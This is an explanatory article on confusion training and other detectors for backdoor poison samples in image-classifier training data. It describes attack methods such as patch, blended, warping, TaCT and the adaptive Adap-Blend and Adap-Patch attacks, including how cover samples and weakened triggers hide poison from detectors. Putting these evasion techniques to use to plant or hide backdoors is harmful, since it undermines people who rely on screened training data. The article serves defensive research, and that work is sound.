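# Confusion training: detecting backdoor poison samples by training a model to fit them

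## What a poison detector has to find

Confusion training (CT) is a method for finding planted examples in a machine-learning model's training data. These examples teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Someone who has gathered images or files from untrusted sources can run CT on them, discard what it flags and train on the rest. The method comes from Princeton University. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), posted in May 2022, described a first version and tested it on two datasets and eight types of attack. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023, described the finished method and tested it on four datasets and 14 types of attack.

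### How a few altered images plant a backdoor

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It does so by a long chain of arithmetic, and adjustable numbers called parameters govern the result; ResNet18, the image network that the Princeton group mostly uses, has about 11 million of them. Training sets the parameters from examples that come with the right answer attached, the label. A loss function L measures how far the model's answer lies from the label, and the trainer looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

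θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so training proceeds by small steps. The training program draws a random batch of examples, works out which way each parameter should move to lower the loss on that batch, moves it slightly, and draws another batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

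CIFAR-10 is a standard test bed for this research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, dog and ship, with 5,000 training images per class. Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer "airplane" whenever a small black-and-white square appears in the corner of a picture. The attacker takes 150 training images from other classes, such as dogs and ships, stamps the square on them, changes their labels to "airplane" and puts them back. Those 150 images are the poison samples, airplane is the target class, and the poison rate is 150 out of 50,000, or 0.3%.

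A model that classifies the pictures by their content gets all 150 poison samples wrong, because nothing about a dog predicts the label "airplane". Examples that the model fits badly change its parameters the most, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The model can easily lower its loss by learning "square means airplane", and it gives up no accuracy elsewhere because the square appears on every poison sample and on no clean images. With batches of 128 images, only about one batch in three contains any poison, but training on CIFAR-10 often runs for 200 epochs, so the model trains on each poison sample 200 times.

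A backdoor attack can work with fewer than 150 poison samples. Turner and colleagues planted a corner-patch backdoor in CIFAR-10 with about 75 altered images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports an attack that worked more than 90% of the time with around 50 poison samples among some 600,000 face photographs.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor because the test images carry no trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a certain sticker on it. The backdoor lowered accuracy on signs without the sticker by less than one percentage point.

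### The kinds of attack

The square and the sticker are patch triggers, and "BadNet" is now the usual name for attacks that use them. A blended trigger instead covers the whole image faintly. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern k, in one case a Hello Kitty drawing, into each image x using α·k + (1 − α)·x. With α at 0.2, each pixel is one fifth drawing and four fifths photograph. Later papers call this attack Blend.

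Both attacks give their poison samples visibly wrong labels. Turner and colleagues used a simple filter to find such samples. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set with 100 poison samples among 50,000 images, and sorted the images by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poison samples, and a person looking at those samples could see that their labels were wrong.

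A clean-label attack removes the clue by using only poison samples whose labels look correct. Simply stamping the square on real airplanes works poorly because the model can recognize the airplanes without it, so training does little to link the square to the label. When Turner and colleagues tried this, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the target class stamped. They then distorted the images slightly before adding the square, which made them hard for a model to classify but still easy for a person to recognize. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

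Other attackers vary the trigger from image to image, which defeats a search for one repeated pattern. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps every image slightly with the same displacement field. Because the field moves existing pixels, the change in pixel values differs from image to image. People asked to tell altered images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. ISSBA, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), hides a string of the attacker's choice in each image as faint noise that differs for each one.

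An attacker who uses a subtler trigger usually has to alter more training samples. Qi and colleagues tried to give each attack the lowest poison rate at which it still worked well. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.3% for the patch and the blended trigger, 2% for ISSBA and 5% for WaNet. The WaNet attack therefore uses 2,500 poison samples. It also uses 5,000 cover samples, which are warped images that keep their correct labels and make the backdoor harder to detect.

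In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on inputs from a class the attacker has picked. For example, adding a small square to an image might make the model classify automobiles as airplanes but not change how it classifies dogs. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, TaCT, which also relies on cover samples.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

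In *BadNets* and *WaNet*, the attacker trains the model before giving it to the victim, and so can tamper with any part of the process. CT addresses a narrower case, in which the attacker acts only through the data. The attacker may alter less than half of the dataset and may know the victim's network, training procedure and defense. After handing over the data, the attacker cannot interfere with training or with the machines on which the model later runs.

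Qi and colleagues also require the attack to pose a meaningful threat. A model trained normally on the poisoned data must be about as accurate as one trained on clean data, and it must classify a nontrivial portion of inputs with the trigger as the target class.

The defender controls everything once the data arrives, and can therefore train a model badly on purpose, which CT depends on. The defender also holds a reserved clean set, a small number of examples from a source trustworthy enough to rule out poison. This set needs no labels and can be far too small to train an accurate model on. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a reserved clean set of 2,000 images.

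Many backdoors don't come from poisoned training data, so screening that data doesn't help against them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that edit the weights of a released model or flip single bits in the memory of the computer that runs it.

### Why clean the data and not the model

A defender could also leave the data alone and repair the trained model, for instance by pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs or by training it briefly on trusted examples. But each new model has to be repaired separately, while a cleaned dataset can be used to train any number of models. Qi and colleagues, for example, screened ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, with the small ResNet18 and then trained a model more than ten times that size on the remaining images. Finding only some of the poison samples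 is still useful, because a defender can use them to train a backdoored model to unlearn the backdoor.

Repair is still the only option for someone who downloaded a finished model without its training data. Cleaning the data also requires a new training run afterwards, which matters little if one was already planned.

### How to score a detector

Two of the four standard measures are the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of poison samples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of clean samples that it flags. With its top 300 images counted as flagged, the simple filter of Turner and colleagues had a TPR of about 20% and an FPR of a little under 0.6%.

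The other two describe a model, usually one trained from scratch on the cleaned data. Clean accuracy (ACC) is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that it assigns to the target class. Papers differ on whether ASR includes test images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave them out, whereas the formula in Abbasi and colleagues counts them. This difference can mislead, because a tenth of CIFAR-10 test images belong to the target class, so a harmless model would score about 10% by the second formula and close to zero by the first.

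A low FPR sounds better than it is when poison is rare. Take a detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 1%, and run it on the CIFAR-10 set with 150 poison samples. It flags all 150. It also flags 1% of the 49,850 clean images, about 500. Of the roughly 650 images in the pile, fewer than one in four is poison. In general, with poison rate ρ, the share of flags that are correct is

ρ·TPR / (ρ·TPR + (1 − ρ)·FPR)

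and it depends heavily on ρ, which the defender does not know. For the same detector on 50,000 images:

| Poison rate | Poison samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Share of flags that are poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | about 500 | 9% |
| 0.3% | 150 | about 500 | 23% |
| 1% | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 475 | 84% |

For someone who only wants a safe training set, losing 500 clean images, about 1% of the data, does little harm. Missing poison does much more. A detector that caught half of the 150 poison samples would leave 75, about as many as were enough for the corner-patch backdoor. Qi and colleagues call a detector successful if its TPR exceeds 80%. At exactly 80%, 30 poison samples would remain, and whether 30 are enough depends on the trigger. The researchers therefore also test the retrained model and count the defense as a success only if the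 model's ASR is below 20%.

The false flags are a bigger problem when the question is whether anyone tampered with the data at all. TPR and ASR can't answer this, because only an experimenter who planted the poison and knows the trigger can compute them. Someone screening an unfamiliar dataset has only the flagged images and the accuracy of the retrained model. In the running case, the detector would flag 650 images with the attack and 500 without it, and a modest change in the FPR between runs could hide the difference. Looking through the flagged images would soon reveal the attack if 150 of them had the same square in the corner, but it might not if the trigger were a warp or a faint noise pattern.

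## Why searching an ordinarily trained model can miss the poison

Most detectors that came before CT are what Qi and colleagues call post-hoc. The defender trains a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that any poison plants its backdoor, and then searches the trained model for traces of the attack. Four of the five post-hoc detectors described below search the model's latent representations.

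A latent representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input just before its last layer turns them into class scores. ResNet-20, a small image network, computes 64 numbers per image, and MobileNet-V2 computes 1,280. Each image becomes a point in a space of that many dimensions, and images that the network handles alike lie near each other. The four detectors assume latent separability, meaning that among the samples labeled with the target class, poison and clean samples form two distinct clusters. This separation is expected because the network uses different features to classify both kinds of sample as airplanes. It recognizes a real airplane by features such as wings, but labels a dog with the square in the corner an airplane because of the square.

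### Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in which the poison sticks out. Their detector handles each class separately:

1. Compute the representation R(xᵢ) of every sample with that label, and subtract the class average R̄.
2. Find the direction v along which these centered points vary the most.
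3. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have planted.

This works if the poison lies far enough from the clean samples to pull v toward itself. Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient distance. Let ε be the share of the class that is poison, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If the averages of the two groups lie at least σ·√(6/ε) apart, some cutoff on the score separates all but a small fraction of each group. With 500 poison samples among 5,000 airplanes, this distance is about 8σ. With 150 it is about 14σ, and with 50 about 25σ. The detector can also succeed at shorter distances, but rare poison is harder to find because a few points add little to the variance of the class. v may then follow some ordinary difference among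 airplanes, such as a background of sky or of runway.

Tran and colleagues found that the same calculation failed on raw pixels but often removed all the poison from CIFAR-10 when run on representations. It did worse on other datasets. *PiDAn*, a 2022 paper on a rival detector, reports that removing the top 15% of samples caught less than half of the poison in ImageNet and less than 30% in GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

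*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced Activation Clustering. The method compresses the representations of each class to a few dimensions and splits them in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centers to make the total squared distance from each point to its nearest center small. Because k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is poison, the defender needs a further test to judge whether one of them is poisoned. The defender can compare their sizes, since a clean class tends to split into near-equal halves, or compute the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the clusters separate. The suggested threshold for that score is between 0.10 and 0.15. The defender can also train a new model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed samples. The new model should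 mostly classify real airplanes as airplanes and dogs with a square as dogs.

On handwritten digits, traffic signs and movie reviews, the split put poison and clean samples into different clusters more than 99% of the time. Here too, it may fail when there are few poison samples, because halving a large, spread-out group of clean samples can reduce the total squared distance more than isolating 150 poison samples would, unless the poison samples lie very far from the clean ones.

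### SCAn and SPECTRE

Clean images vary a lot in some directions of the latent space and very little in others. Even a small shift in a direction where clean images vary little can be strong evidence of poison, so SCAn and SPECTRE both rescale the space to give such shifts more weight.

SCAn, the detector in *Demon in the Variant*, writes each representation as r = μ + e, where μ belongs to the class and e is variation such as lighting or pose. It assumes that e follows the same distribution in every clean class, which the defender estimates from a small trusted set. SCAn then models each class in the suspect data both as a single group and as two groups with separate centers but the same spread. To fit two groups, it assigns the samples at random, then alternates between computing the centers and reassigning each sample to the group it fits better until nothing changes. If a likelihood-ratio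 test shows that the two-group model fits much better, SCAn reports the class as contaminated. The assumption of shared variation is natural for faces and traffic signs, the tasks SCAn was built for. It is less obvious for CIFAR-10, where ships and frogs have few poses in common.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) does not require trusted examples. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples from the contaminated data itself, using robust statistics, which a minority of bad points cannot move far. It then whitens the representations, rescaling them so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction. Poison that barely showed before can then dominate the variation.

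Robustness is essential here. If the poison enters the covariance estimate, whitening flattens the poison's direction along with all the others. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) contains a proof that a search for the direction of greatest variance then returns a random one. To score the whitened samples, SPECTRE uses a formula from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019):

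τᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ U (xᵢ − x̄)

The matrix U weights several high-variance directions at once, whereas Spectral Signatures uses only one, so the QUE score can detect outliers that lie in different directions.

### STRIP

*STRIP* tests how much a model's prediction changes when an image is mixed with others, without using latent representations. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed it to catch inputs with a trigger while a model is in use, and Qi and colleagues adapted it to training data. The detector overlays the image on randomly chosen clean images, has the model classify each mixture, and computes the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p·log p over the classes. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it puts most of it on one. Mixtures made from an ordinary dog image tend to have high entropy, but those made from a dog image with the square still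 contain the square, so the model keeps predicting "airplane" and the entropy stays low.

The test assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture and survives being mixed with another photograph. A solid patch does both, but a drawing blended in at 20% strength becomes even fainter after the mixing.

### How an attacker hides the second cluster

All five detectors benefit when the trigger alone determines the model's prediction. In an experiment in *Demon in the Variant*, models backdoored with an ordinary patch attack on GTSRB assigned at least 98.7% of random pictures bearing the trigger to the target class, even though the pictures contained no traffic sign. A representation that consists almost entirely of the trigger is easy to distinguish from that of a real sign.

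TaCT prevents this with cover samples. The attacker puts the trigger on automobiles and labels them "airplane", but also puts it on other classes, such as dogs and frogs, and leaves their labels correct. The model can't fit both groups with the rule "trigger means airplane". It has to learn "trigger on an automobile means airplane", so it has to represent both the automobile and the trigger. Few cover samples are needed. In a GTSRB training set with 2% poison and 0.1% cover samples, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the chosen class and 12% of the others. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed poison and clean samples mixed together. STRIP also performed poorly, flagging 54% of clean images when set to catch 95% of trigger images, even when the defender overlaid inputs only on images from the attacker's chosen class, which a real defender could not identify.

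The Princeton group (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) took the idea further in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They put the trigger on images from all classes and randomly chose which ones would keep their correct labels and serve as cover samples. No simple rule separates the poison from the cover samples, so the model has to combine the trigger with incidental details of each image. The cover samples also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and a stronger one on the finished model.

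Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch put this into practice. Adap-Blend starts from the Blend attack and cuts the trigger picture into 16 tiles. Each altered training image receives a random half of the tiles at 15% strength, and half of the altered images keep their correct labels. The attacker then activates the backdoor in the trained model by applying the whole picture at 20% strength. Adap-Patch adds one of four partly transparent patches to each altered training image, and two thirds of these images keep their correct labels. The attacker later activates the backdoor with two opaque patches at once. Varying the trigger also makes the poison samples less likely to gather in one cluster.

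In the main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 and 150 poison samples per attack, SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poison from each of six older attacks, but only 6.9% from Adap-Blend and none from Adap-Patch. Spectral Signatures found 13% and 10% from these two newer attacks, and Activation Clustering and SCAn found none from either. After SPECTRE had cleaned the data, retrained models still had an attack success rate of 69% for Adap-Blend and 95% for Adap-Patch. The silhouette scores of the true poison and clean groups were between 0.26 and 0.47 for the older attacks, but only about 0.1 for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch.

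The attacker pays for this concealment. The same experiment with different numbers of cover samples, and always 150 poison samples, gave these results for Adap-Blend:

| Cover samples | ASR without defense | Poison that SPECTRE found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

Using cover samples with an unweakened trigger brought the ASR down to 52%, so the attack needs both the cover samples and the weakened trigger. Using less poison alone was not enough to avoid detection, since SPECTRE still found 84% of the poison in a plain Blend attack with only 50 poison samples. At 1,000 poison samples, the adaptive attacks became considerably easier to detect because such a common pattern leaves a strong signal even with cover samples.

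Separation also depends on the network architecture, which the attacker may not control. Qi and colleagues plotted Adap-Blend's representations in two networks and saw a much clearer separation in ResNet18, with 11.2 million parameters, than in their version of ResNet-20, with 270,000. But network size doesn't reliably predict whether a defense will find the poison. Spectral Signatures found 59% of Adap-Blend's poison with VGG-16 and 3% with MobileNet-V2, while SPECTRE found none with either.

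### What the five detectors caught

The broadest comparison is in the CT paper, where Qi and colleagues ran each detector three times per attack with ResNet18. The table gives the average TPR for some of the attacks. CL is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues.

| Dataset and attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
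| CIFAR-10, Blend | 91.8% | 65.6% | 93.1% | 100% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CL | 58.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 87.2% | 94.8% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 25.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 77.8% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 51.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 0.9% |
| GTSRB, BadNet | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB, Blend | 93.7% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 58.4% |
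| GTSRB, WaNet | 54.0% | 0% | 93.1% | 0% | 9.5% |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 35.9% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |

All five catch the plain patch, but for other attacks, a good result on one dataset doesn't reliably predict a good result on another. SPECTRE passes the 80% mark for 10 of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 but for only 4 of the 9 on GTSRB. Against TaCT, SCAn finds none of the poison on CIFAR-10 and all of it on GTSRB, while SPECTRE does the reverse. Some averages also mask all-or-nothing results in individual runs. Activation Clustering averages 65.6% on Blend with a standard deviation of 46 points, which is about what two nearly perfect runs and one complete miss would produce.

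To limit false positives, SCAn and SPECTRE first pick out suspicious classes and remove samples only from those. SPECTRE cleaned the half of the classes with the highest QUE scores, removing from each up to 1.5 times as many samples as there were poison samples. If it had cleaned the target class, it would have removed some poison by chance alone. It removed none in any of the three runs, so it almost certainly never selected the target class and never used its ranking of samples within that class.

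Spectral Signatures avoids this mistake by cleaning every class, but it also removes clean data. Its FPR on CIFAR-10 was about 4% with 150 poison samples, and 48% with WaNet's 2,500. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it removed 15% of the images, compared with 10% for STRIP, 7.5% for SPECTRE, 3.5% for Activation Clustering and 2.4% for SCAn. Qi and colleagues also gave Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE the true poison rate, which no real defender would know.

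A defense with a higher TPR did not always leave a weaker backdoor. SPECTRE missed 22% of Adap-Patch's poison on CIFAR-10, about 33 images, but the retrained model had an ASR of only 1.1%. SCAn missed 4.5% of Blend's poison on GTSRB, about 18 images, and the ASR was still 37%.

SPECTRE's detection rate for Adap-Blend is 90.2% in the CT paper but 6.9% in the earlier paper. The two experiments used different networks. In the earlier one, SPECTRE also cleaned only the single most suspicious class, so it missed all the poison if it chose the wrong class. The number of cover samples does not explain the gap, because the CT paper lists 300 for Adap-Blend and the earlier paper used 150, and more cover samples should have made detection harder. SPECTRE's detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network and the number of classes cleaned.

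### What the formal argument proves

Qi and colleagues attribute these failures to the post-hoc approach itself, and they state the alternative as a pair of optimization problems. Let D be the suspect dataset and A the ordinary training procedure. A characteristic φ is whatever the detector reads off the model for each sample, such as its latent representation, and a decision rule ξ turns φ into a verdict of poison or clean. With b as the highest acceptable FPR, the post-hoc defender solves

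Q_post = max over ξ of TPR(φ, θ, ξ), subject to FPR(φ, θ, ξ) ≤ b, where θ = A(D)

The proactive defender may also replace A with any other training procedure A′:

Q_pro = max over ξ and A′ of TPR(φ, θ′, ξ), subject to FPR(φ, θ′, ξ) ≤ b, where θ′ = A′(D)

The paper's nondegradation corollary is that Q_pro ≥ Q_post for the same φ, b and D. This is true because ordinary training is one of the procedures available to the proactive defender, and adding options can never lower a maximum.

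For the same reason, the corollary is not evidence for any particular proactive detector. A defender who trains on pure noise has also chosen an A′, but will find nothing. The corollary compares the best possible choices, which a defender who does not know the poison cannot identify. It also holds φ fixed, so it does not apply to a comparison between CT, which uses the predicted label, and SPECTRE, which uses the latent representation.

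The table records how well particular decision rules performed, which may fall short of Q_post, the best that any rule could do with the same model. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the best straight boundary between poison and clean representations, the two groups still differed under their adaptive attacks, though much less than usual. The representations therefore contained some information that the detectors had failed to extract, so better post-hoc detectors may be possible.

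### Newer post-hoc detectors

Several newer detection methods are claimed to catch attacks that defeated the older ones. They include two from 2025, TED-LaST and Telltale, which was presented at the NDSS security symposium. AGPD, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference that year, uses gradients with respect to the network's internal activations.

SCR, a detector from 2026, goes back to latent representations and asks how much of each one clean samples can account for. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start with a network trained on the suspect data in the ordinary way, and with 30 trusted, labeled samples per class. For each suspect sample with representation h, SCR finds the blend of trusted samples of the same class that comes closest to it. The weights αⱼ may not be negative and must add up to 1, and they minimize

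‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²

where hⱼ are the trusted representations and the λ term keeps the weights from piling onto one sample. Subtracting the blend from h leaves a residual r. A blend of airplanes can reproduce most of an ordinary airplane but not the effect of a trigger, so that effect should remain in r. An unusual airplane leaves a large residual as well, but one that points in a direction of its own.

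SCR therefore looks for a shift that many samples share. In each class, it fits two groups to the residuals, one centered on zero and the other on an unknown shift u. It treats a class as suspicious if its shift exceeds the typical shift by more than ten times the median deviation across classes. Within such a class, it scores each sample by how far its residual r extends in the direction of u. It sets the cutoff using the trusted samples, reconstructing each from the others.

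Yang and colleagues tested SCR and eight other detectors on twelve attacks. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the two other datasets in their comparison, have 100 and 200 classes.

| Average TPR / FPR | SCR | AGPD | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 4.1% | 40.0% / 0% | 86.0% / 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% / 0.4% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 65.9% / 0% | 65.6% / 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% | 65.7% / 0% | 66.1% / 0.3% |

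On CIFAR-10, SCR found 98.6% of Adap-Blend's poison and 99.8% of TaCT's. AGPD found 97.0% and 95.2%, but it found no poison in three of the four clean-label attacks. SPECTRE was given the true target class and the number of poison samples. SCR flagged no class in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, which makes it more useful than the older detectors for finding out whether an attack took place.

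Both of SCR's later steps matter. Without the comparison between classes, its false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. When Yang and colleagues scored samples by the residual's size and ignored its direction, the true positive rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100.

These results count against the idea that ordinary training destroys the evidence, but they are less decisive for rare poison. The CIFAR-10 test of Adap-Blend used 500 poison samples, a rate of 1%, whereas Qi and colleagues had used 150 and found that the attack hides less well as the number grows. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 500 training images, so a 1% poison rate gives the target class about as many poison samples as clean ones, and a 5% rate gives it about five times as many. SPECTRE's robust statistics work only when the poison is a minority, so the setup partly explains its low average on CIFAR-100.

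SCR also assumes a single target class. If an attacker gave every class its own backdoor, all the shifts would grow and none would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

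## Choosing the clean examples, the model and the settings

Someone who runs CT has to supply a reserved clean set, pick a network and fix a handful of settings. By default, CT first trains the network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, backdoor included. It then continues for 6,000 steps, each with two batches. One comes from the suspect data, with the labels it arrived with. The other, the confusion batch, comes from the reserved clean set and gets new random wrong labels at every step. The network minimizes

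(L_suspect + (λ − 1) · L_confusion) / λ

where λ, the confusion factor, is 20, so the confusion batch weighs 19 times as much as the suspect batch. The network forgets how to classify ordinary images. But no image in the confusion batch carries the trigger, so the network can go on fitting the poison samples.

CT then keeps the half of the suspect data with the lowest loss and starts again on that half. It runs six rounds, and the share it keeps shrinks to 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100 of the dataset. The last round produces the inference model. CT flags a sample if the inference model predicts the sample's label and the class test, a statistical test similar to SCAn's, finds two groups in the sample's class.

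### How many clean examples

Qi and colleagues used 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 by default, and also tried 1,000, 500 and 250. The table compares the largest and smallest sets, with ACC measured after retraining.

| Attack | TPR with 2,000 | TPR with 250 | FPR with 2,000 | FPR with 250 | ACC with 2,000 | ACC with 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.2% | 12.5% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
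| BadNet | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 14.4% | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| Blend | 100% | 100% | 1.6% | 19.3% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| ISSBA | 100% | 99.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| WaNet | 96.5% | 95.6% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 84.3% | 2.8% | 17.2% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 92.7% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 92.8% | 91.7% |

The smaller set mainly increases false positives. Against Adap-Blend, CT with 250 clean images caught about 139 of the 150 poison samples but also threw out about 10,700 clean images, so roughly one flag in 78 was correct. With 2,000 clean images, one in 13 was correct. Twenty-five images per class cannot include every kind of airplane, so the network may still fit a clean airplane that resembles nothing in the confusion batch, and CT will then flag it as poison.

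Using 250 clean images may be acceptable for someone who only wants a safe training set. The retrained models' accuracy stayed above 91% in every case, and no attack succeeded on more than about 5% of inputs with the trigger. But 250 images are too few to tell whether the data has been tampered with, because CT then flags about 6,250 images even in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

Overall accuracy may also hide uneven damage across classes. CT removes images only from classes it finds suspicious, and two CIFAR-10 classes hold only 10,000 images in total, so it must have removed images from at least three classes in at least one run to average 10,700 false flags. Even in the default setup, accuracy drops more than the low FPR would suggest. On unpoisoned data, CT removed 2.2% of the images and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2%, whereas STRIP removed 10% and the retrained model reached 92.8%. This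 is possibly because CT's false positives come from a few classes, which then lose a large share of their images. A user should count the flags per class and test the retrained model on each class separately.

The number of clean examples does not have to grow in proportion to the dataset. For ImageNet, Qi and colleagues used 5,000 clean images, about five per class, and CT wrongly flagged 0.1% of the data. They suspect that a large, varied dataset is harder for the network to memorize while the confusion batches disrupt its training.

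### Where trusted examples come from

In all these experiments, the clean images came from the test split of the same dataset, so they matched the training data as closely as possible. A real defender may have to take new photographs or buy some from a trusted supplier, and these will differ from the training data in lighting, framing and choice of subject.

How much this matters for CT is unknown, but *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tests it on a related detector that also uses trusted images to change training. The detector screened a CIFAR-10 set with 5% patch poison, using trusted images from other collections. It found 98.6% of the poison with images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, and 87.3% with STL-10, another set of everyday objects. With German traffic signs, it found none of the poison and flagged every clean image.

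The trusted images should also cover all the classes. *SAGE* (2026) describes a detector that starts from a few verified clean and poisoned examples and reports fewer false positives when the clean ones are balanced across classes. The same probably holds for CT, because the model would keep the normal link between image and label for any class missing from the confusion batches.

Poison in the trusted set is a more serious problem. Suppose one image with the attacker's square slips into a reserved clean set of 2,000. CT must avoid the correct labels, which it takes from the ordinarily trained model. That model has the backdoor and classifies the image as an airplane. CT therefore gives the image every label except "airplane", which trains the network to break the link between the square and "airplane" that CT relies on.

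If the two batches are the same size, each of the 2,000 reserved images is drawn 25 times as often as each of the 50,000 suspect images, and counts 19 times as much each time. In the first round, the stray image therefore has 475 times the weight of one poison sample, and more than three times the weight of all 150 together. In a reserved set of 250 images, its weight would be eight times as large. These figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and the imbalance shrinks in later rounds as the suspect set gets smaller.

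Experiments on other detectors suggest that a few poisoned images in the trusted set can ruin detection. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that uses 100 trusted images to learn the frequency patterns of triggers. The detector caught 99.95% of patch poison when all 100 images were clean, but 3.1% when one was poisoned. Pan and colleagues found that ten poison samples among 1,000 trusted images made their own detector useless.

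A defender therefore cannot simply draw the trusted set from the suspect data. With 150 poison samples in 50,000 images, a random draw of 2,000 contains six on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 0.2%. A draw of 250 contains at least one poison sample slightly more than half the time.

People can't reliably pick out the poison by eye either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 workers from three data-labeling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The workers missed about 11% of the poison when the attack had changed both image and label. When it had changed only the image, as clean-label attacks do, they missed more than 86%, little better than guessing. At that rate, inspecting a draw of 2,000 would still leave in about five of the six poison samples from a clean-label attack.

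Meta-Sift, the method Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for a small clean subset inside the poisoned data. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean samples does badly on poisoned ones. It therefore looks for the part B of the dataset D that makes the loss on the rest as high as possible:

B* = argmax over B of Σ L(z, θ(B)), summed over all samples z in D but not in B

where θ(B) is the model trained on B alone. B must hold equally many samples of each class and at least half of the data. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how firmly it belongs in B. A small second network computes the weight from the sample's loss. After one ordinary pass through the data, the method makes a second pass in which it alternates between two updates. It trains the classifier on the weighted samples, and it adjusts the second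 network so that samples with low weight have high loss.

Meta-Sift repeats this with several pairs of networks, gives each pair randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, and averages the weights. The samples with the highest weights in each class become the trusted set. On CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 images with no poison samples under each of twelve attacks. This took about 500 seconds on one graphics card, roughly a tenth as long as an ordinary training run in the same study.

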